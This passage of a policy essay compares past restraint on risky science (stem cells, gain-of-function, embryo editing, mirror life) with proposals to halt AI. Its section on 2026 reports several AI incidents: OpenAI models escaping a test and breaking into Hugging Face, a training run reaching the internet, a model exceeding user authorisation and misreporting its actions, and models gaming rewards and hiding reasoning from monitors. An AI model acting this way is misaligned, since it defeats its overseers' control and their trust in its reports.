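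American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, when scientists spent most of the year waiting for a decision, and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically detectable by 2007.

The country's top 25 universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard's stem-cell institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists had to keep this research physically separate from anything the federal government paid for, which required extra laboratories and money. State governments also promised funds, but none paid for research projects until December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

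American scientists also worked with colleagues in countries that had looser rules. The number of papers by these international teams dropped in 2001 but not in later years. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for the field, hoping to get ahead, but Furman and colleagues could not measure how much each country gained from the American policy.

The policy could have reduced worldwide research in the field by roughly a fifth from 2002 to 2007. American output was about 41% below expectations in those years, and Americans had written about half of the papers before 2001. This estimate assumes that foreign scientists did no more than they would have done without the policy. The true loss was probably smaller, because some foreign scientists had more support than before.

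The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* even argues that the limits increased total funding by drawing in states, companies and charities. That may be true, but the research still fell behind for several years while laboratories found the new money. A government that refuses to fund a popular field can therefore expect to gain a little time. Its refusal also changes who does the work, which matters if the new funders are less careful than the government.

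### Risky virus research

In 2011 two groups of scientists announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily halted such experiments for about a year. Experiments that give a microbe new or stronger abilities are called gain-of-function research. In 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for such research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. A framework for reviewing these projects followed in 2017, and funding could resume (Reason, 2025).

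Supporters of the research say it helps them prepare for dangerous natural viruses. Critics fear that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. The pause of 2014 to 2017 did not settle this disagreement. Like the Asilomar conference, it ended with a procedure, but the disputed experiments are much more dangerous than those that worried scientists in 1975. Researchers cannot find out by trial and error how often an engineered flu virus would escape and cause a pandemic.

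The government has since tightened its rules again. On 5 May 2025, the day before a new policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to end funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came out in July 2026, almost 11 months late. In the meantime, federal agencies had to suspend funding for any project that might qualify, and the suspension will last until they issue detailed guidance and set up the new reviews.

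*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. Research that seeks or is likely to produce one of these outcomes loses federal funding if it could also seriously harm society. If the outcome is possible but not likely, an independent board must review the project first. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of microbes. A list is easier to apply, but it misses dangerous experiments on unlisted microbes.

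Scientists have to judge their own proposals first. Each year, the board can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists say the rules do not apply. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy does not ban privately funded research, which officials say would take a new law, though universities that receive federal money must report such work. It also does not prohibit designing dangerous microbes on a computer, unless the project involves certain foreign countries or institutions. The stem-cell case suggests that private donors could replace some of the lost money, but they seem less likely to do so here because patients' groups and drug companies have little to gain from a more contagious virus. Other governments may have more reason to pay. The United States can withhold its own money from laboratories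 abroad, but it can only encourage their governments to stop.

### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has confirmed a case. Chinese scientists have since cloned monkeys, so technical difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the lack of human clones. But cloning often fails or produces sick animals, and few people want a cloned child. This is a weak case of restraint by AI Impacts' test, because most of those who held back gave up very little.

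More people would want to edit an embryo's genes to spare a child a disease. The child would pass the changes on to later generations, so a mistake could affect people who had no say in it. Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) reports that scientists at an international meeting in Washington in December 2015 said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with such editing until they understood the risks better and society broadly agreed. The Chinese Academy of Sciences helped organise the meeting. None of the academies involved could enforce the statement.

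Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana. According to Foong (2025), in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, he said he had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make them resistant to HIV. One scientist was enough to break the whole field's restraint, as we would expect from the unilateralist's curse.

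The Chinese government changed the law, and He Jiankui spent three years in prison (Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He has since returned to gene-editing research, without government support. Several leading scientists called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on editing the human germline, which governments could lift once certain conditions were met. The head of NIH supported them, but other scientists disagreed (BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*).

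Three start-ups have considered editing embryos for use in pregnancies, and one of them closed in March 2026 (Undark, 2026). Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025), and repeated their position that November after reports of commercial plans. In June 2026 the biologist Paul Knoepfler called for a temporary halt after a laboratory at Columbia University reported progress with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, 2026).

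More than seven years after He Jiankui's announcement, these companies were still only making plans. The threat of prison and the anger of other scientists have probably deterred some people, though the technique's remaining risks must also have put off many parents and doctors. Restraint could survive his breach because edited children do not endanger everyone else. The first breach involving a self-copying organism might do so much harm that there would be no chance to restore restraint.

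### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism in which all these molecules were reversed. No one has made one, but chemists have made mirror-image proteins and DNA, which could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

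In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making a mirror bacterium, and published a 299-page technical report explaining why. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it, and many predators could not digest it. It would find less to eat than other bacteria, but if it found enough, it might spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

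Some of these scientists had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves but changed their minds after studying the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that making one would take at least another decade and a large investment. They wanted research on mirror molecules to continue, but asked scientists not to create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be exceptionally dangerous. They also asked funders to refuse such projects (UNIAN's *Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*).

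This resembles the moratorium that Freitas proposed in 2000 for self-copying machines. Governments ignored his proposal, but the United States acted within 20 months of the mirror-life warning. A footnote to its July 2026 policy counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so scientists cannot use federal money for it. One likely reason for the difference is that mirror life requires no disputed physics. Ordinary bacteria show that such cells can work, and the warning came from experts on how to build them.

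Most other steps have been meetings and recommendations. Scientists at a 2025 conference in Paris called for international action (Euro2day, *Βακτήρια-καθρέφτες απειλούν να εξαφανίσουν τη ζωή στη Γη*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, followed by regulation of the key technologies. Scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general concluded that mirror molecules carry little risk but that self-copying mirror life could be catastrophic (United Nations University).

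There is still some doubt about the danger, because nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules could help such a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect cells. Scientists can safely study part of this question by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that cannot copy themselves, but they cannot follow the example of Asilomar and relax the rules after cautious experiments with the organism itself.

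Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) take this argument furthest in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They want governments to act before anyone can build a mirror organism, because they think even the first one might be impossible to contain and there would be few reliable signs that somebody was about to make it. Under their plan, written for the research organisation RAND, the United States would work with China from the start, avoid secrecy, and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspected another country of doing so.

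The argument about less careful developers is weak for mirror bacteria. Making them first would not protect a country from anyone else's, so racing would not help it. Grace's game of certain destruction describes the situation fairly well, as long as everyone believes the warning. Kalra and colleagues worry about people who don't believe it, or who think they could control mirror bacteria well enough to use them as a weapon.

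Restraint also means giving up little, because scientists can get most of the expected medical benefits without making a living mirror cell. Strictly speaking, mirror life does not meet AI Impacts' definition, since its creators would be in as much danger as everyone else. The case is better evidence of whether people can recognise a shared danger in time than of whether they will give up something valuable for the sake of others.

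Making a mirror cell is clearly forbidden, but it is less clear which of the steps leading to one are. A mirror ribosome, for instance, would help chemists make mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The materials are available around the world, so governments cannot control the work by restricting a scarce input, as they can with AI chips. The Straits Times recommends that suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

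Scientists may also have less than the decade they expected, because AI is speeding up the design of biological molecules. KZ24 reports that *The Economist* has called for limits on AI systems that could help people create mirror organisms.

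## Attempts to slow AI itself

People who want to slow AI have to persuade companies to hold back work that already brings in money, whereas the scientists who warned about mirror life asked colleagues not to build something that was probably a decade away. The first versions of the argument for delay proposed slowing nanotechnology while researchers made AI safe, but most supporters of delay now want to slow AI itself.

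### From nanotechnology to AI

Ordinary chips, rather than nanotechnology, supplied the computers that Yudkowsky had expected to make AI easy to build. Holding back molecular assemblers would therefore now give AI safety researchers almost no extra time.

Nanotechnology still appears in the argument, but as something AI might bring. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) lists molecular manufacturing among the things people hope to get from superhuman AI, and thinks the technology would be incredibly difficult to manage if it arrived suddenly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also gives advanced nanotechnology as an example of what superintelligence might make possible. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's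 Singularity Institute.

Yudkowsky has reversed his position on halting AI development. In 2001 he opposed giving up AI development because he expected a ban to give the lead to a rogue state or fringe group, and he thought a careful team could make AI safe with little extra effort. In a March 2023 *Time* article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

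He now thought the safety problem could easily take 30 years to solve, since AI had taken more than 60 to reach its present level. He also thought researchers would have to succeed at the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He no longer believed that any country could win the race, because he expected superhuman AI built with anything like present knowledge to kill everyone, including the people who made it.

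Given this last belief, most of his earlier objection no longer applies. A ban that lets a careless group build AI first is a disaster if a careful group would otherwise have succeeded. But if the careful group would fail too, even a ban that somebody eventually breaks gives people extra years to live and to work on the problem.

He still thought a single defector could ruin everything, so he wanted governments to shut down the largest computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and lower the limit on computing power for training as methods improved. They would destroy a rogue data centre by air strike if necessary, and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. This plan could not have stopped the lone hacker he imagined in 2001, but by 2023 the leading models needed thousands of specialised chips, which governments could try to track.

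In 2008 Yudkowsky called strategies that need nearly everyone's cooperation unworkable, and in 2023 he wrote that adopting this one would feel like a miracle. He took a little hope from friends who told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard of the danger, often said that perhaps nobody should build such AI.

### The six-month letter

Earlier that month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre helped to found, had published a much smaller request. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Other AI work could continue.

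Companies and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules that made AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They would also help governments set up regulators, track large collections of chips and fund safety research. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments would impose a moratorium. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not explain how to verify it, as Fortune (2023) noted.

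The companies did not pause. The following February, Aguirre cited estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra had taken a few times as much computing power to train as GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company within months. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

Governments could begin some of the work on the list without a pause, as Britain did later that year when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, but they could hardly have finished it in six months. The modest request was no easier to grant than Yudkowsky's, probably because the same companies would have had to give up the same lead, with no assurance that their rivals would stop.

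### Where to draw the line

Developers cannot be sure before training a model whether it will be more powerful than GPT-4, but they can count the calculations that training will take, and several later proposals set their limits by that number.

Aguirre estimated in 2024 that training GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁵ calculations. He wanted to stop near that level because such models already matched ordinary people at many intellectual tasks, and nobody knew how much further AI could go before people lost control of it. In *How to not build AGI*, part of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposed a starting limit of 10²⁷, about a hundred times GPT-4's total. One likely reason for the higher limit is that several companies had already passed GPT-4's level, and it is harder to win support for a limit that forbids what companies have already done.

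He would also limit a system to 10²⁰ calculations a second. By his earlier estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs at most about 10¹⁶ a second to keep up with human thought, so the limit would still allow the equivalent of a research team of 10,000 copies.

Aguirre relies on the law to cover much of what these limits would miss. Developers would be liable for any harm from a system that was highly capable, general and able to act alone, even if they had not been negligent, and in some cases they could face criminal charges. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that the system was safe or lacked one of the three properties. A self-driving car, for example, acts alone but is not general. Later, regulators would issue licences, with stricter requirements for more capable systems.

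Scher and colleagues want a much lower limit of 10²⁴ calculations per training run. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second per chip, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one.

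Better training methods would make these limits less safe. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10²⁴ calculations would produce a model that takes more than 2 × 10²⁶ today. They would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, although they agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

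The third approach uses no numbers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (Bloomberg: *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

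This wording attracted people who agree on little else, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute has counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the 2023 letter. But a regulator could not enforce the wording as it stands, because superintelligence would probably come after a series of ordinary improvements, and somebody would have to decide which of them to forbid.

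### Who would enforce a halt

Aguirre expects enforcement to involve only a handful of large companies, because so few make advanced chips. A chip could connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. He argues that the latest chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of these controls.

Scher and colleagues trust such controls much less, because the owner of a chip that inspectors cannot find could decline to install the necessary update. They want inspectors to have physical access to large collections of chips, including those sold before the treaty began. This would be more intrusive than Aguirre's plan, but it better fits the distrust between the United States and China.

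Those two countries would lead the council that runs the treaty. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped and nobody else did, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty's members would therefore press the rest of the world to join, and would sanction any country that built dangerous AI. If sanctions failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. This wording is vaguer than Yudkowsky's proposal for air strikes, but does not rule them out.

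Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that people give up on verification too quickly. He recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets. They sawed the aircraft in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suggested that the United States and China could destroy AI chips in matching numbers. Each would then know how many chips the other had destroyed, though not how many it had left.

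### What would end it

Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause ends by default, while a moratorium continues until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could end a pause by refusing to extend it, but both would have to agree to lift a moratorium. He thinks it is right to require that agreement because nobody has yet shown that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the right to create it.

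He admits that a moratorium could backfire. It might provoke a backlash, or leave many developers just below the limit with a growing stock of chips, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended. Governments could reduce this danger by restricting the machines that make the chips. A long moratorium might also become easier to keep, as investors stopped betting on superintelligence and people got used to living without it. He takes some hope from human cloning, which moral disapproval has helped to restrain without inspectors in every laboratory.

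The 2025 statement would lift its prohibition only after there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely. It does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. It would still have the effect of a ban if no developer could meet that requirement.

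Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions. Safety researchers would need a several-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and would have to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue the work. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

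| Proposal | What would stop | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The companies, or governments if they refused | Time, after at least six months |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs | Governments, by force if necessary | No stated date |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Training above 10²⁷ calculations, and very fast systems | National regulators, through chip hardware, under an international agreement | A later decision, based on better science and global discussion |
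| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training above 10²⁴ calculations, and research towards superintelligence | A council led by the United States and China | Proven safety methods and strong controls, perhaps after decades |
| Ord, July 2026 | Development of superintelligence | Governments, starting with a verified US-China deal | A compelling case for lifting it |

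### What developers did in 2026

In 2026 the heads of AI companies themselves began to ask for slower progress. In June Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work, and in July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that they might need to slow down voluntarily. According to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed it.

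On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (Hindustan Times, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning*). He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

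Altman and Musk both said they agreed. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every company, common safety rules that limit unchecked progress, and cooperation between countries, including authoritarian ones. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sounds Alarm Over Pace Of AI Development* points out that he was not asking for a full stop or a moratorium on training.

OpenAI had already responded to the break-in by pausing parts of its training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet. This research could resume once it met new security requirements, and OpenAI said it would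 move safety work to the more secure systems first.

This pause was better designed than the 2023 letter in one respect, because OpenAI specified which work would stop and what would let it resume. But only OpenAI enforced it, and the new precautions did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The incident made OpenAI delay training its most powerful models that month.

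At the end of September OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a model that keeps trying is also more likely to do things nobody has allowed.

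OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited about a month longer than planned. Shelving a model protects the public from it, but the company can still learn from it when building the next one. Shelving a model therefore buys much less time than not training it.

Some employees want to go further. On 24 November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models internal, and whether to go on training new ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of their worries: that models learn to cheat for rewards in training, and that they increasingly hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them.

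One researcher said that if developers keep making models smarter, the models will be able to "trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Others thought the problems could be fixed. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people, enough to show that employees disagree but not which side most of them take.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

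### Where the US government stands

Only governments can bind every company in a country, and the US government has not agreed to slow AI. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he had softened, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

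Trump's condition about China could allow a joint limit, since an agreement that slowed both countries equally would not put the United States behind. But it would need very robust domestic regulation. OpenAI says it will advocate international standards for deciding when AI development should slow or stop, even if they slow work on its own models. Those standards would remain voluntary unless a government was willing to adopt them.

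### Delay for other reasons

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly every one (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Capital B, a news organisation, reported that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These votes were the clearest public decisions against AI that year, but they had little to do with superintelligence.

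If these votes make computing power scarcer, AI may advance more slowly, which would give safety researchers more time whatever the voters' motives. But those motives affect how long the delay lasts. A company can satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power plant and using less water, or by building in another town. It could then train the same model without making it any safer. Fewer data centres would also leave less computing power for safety research.

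Workers may resist AI to protect their jobs. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* compares such workers to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. At most a few thousand people were ever active Luddites, in an industry that employed up to a million, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. Most people wanted cheaper cloth, and the essay predicts that most people will want cheaper legal advice too.

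It concedes that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have much more political influence than the Luddites had. These professions might win limits on where employers can use AI. Such limits would slow the development of more powerful models only indirectly, by reducing AI companies' income.

### Objections and replies

Aguirre, who supports a halt, answers the fear of losing to China by arguing that if humanity loses control of AI, the Chinese Communist Party loses control of China. Ord expects both governments to see this more clearly as AI becomes more capable, as long as progress is gradual. The argument is strong if Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI, but the United States would take a large risk by acting on that assumption without a way to check it.

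Critics also object that whoever controlled the world's computing power could use it to set up a permanent dictatorship. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, and suggest keeping those powers narrow and under international control. They think the present course is worse, because an obedient superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in command of the most powerful technology ever made. However, this reply works only if a superintelligence would obey its owners, and Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they think it probably would not.

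Other opponents say that researchers cannot learn to control advanced AI without building it, so a long halt would waste time while people go on dying. Aguirre replies that people can always build superintelligence later, and that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits. That is true of a delay of a year or two, but at today's death rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during a 30-year halt. He argues more convincingly that existing models and narrow models for science and medicine could provide many of the benefits in the meantime.

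A shorter halt might be enough if AI could do most of the safety research, but Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. Either the first AI systems able to do the research would have to be trustworthy, or people would have to get honest work out of systems they could not trust. Scher and colleagues doubt both, and also doubt that anyone could tell in time whether the plan was working.

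They also reject pausing later, because the pause has to begin before anyone trains an AI that can do much of the work of improving AI. Once such a model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as limit training. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, their treaty may have become too weak within about a year of being written.

People who expect a long wait for superintelligence may see less need to stop now. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave AI about a 20% chance of improving explosively and surpassing every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Ord's forecast is similar, with a median of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world, yet he wants governments to prepare a moratorium now. Because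 treaties can take many years to negotiate, a one-in-five chance of needing one by 2029 is a good reason to start early, though a weaker reason to halt all large training runs immediately.

### What the public and experts want

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of Americans alongside its 2025 statement. It found that 5% supported the present course, which the institute described as "unregulated development", and 73% wanted robust regulation. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Greg Colbourn summarized this result slightly differently in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), writing that the 64% wanted developers to wait until it is "proven".

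Scientific agreement that something is safe is a different standard from proof, since scientists can agree without proof. The word "unregulated" also makes people more likely to say no. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone who did not choose the present course, including people who may have been undecided or wanted only modest rules. The 64% is a better measure of support for a halt, though it does not show how many people would still support one if it cost them money or delayed a medical treatment.

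Researchers have mostly surveyed experts about how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Someone can hold that view and still oppose a halt. Amodei opposes one and continues to build AI, though he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%.
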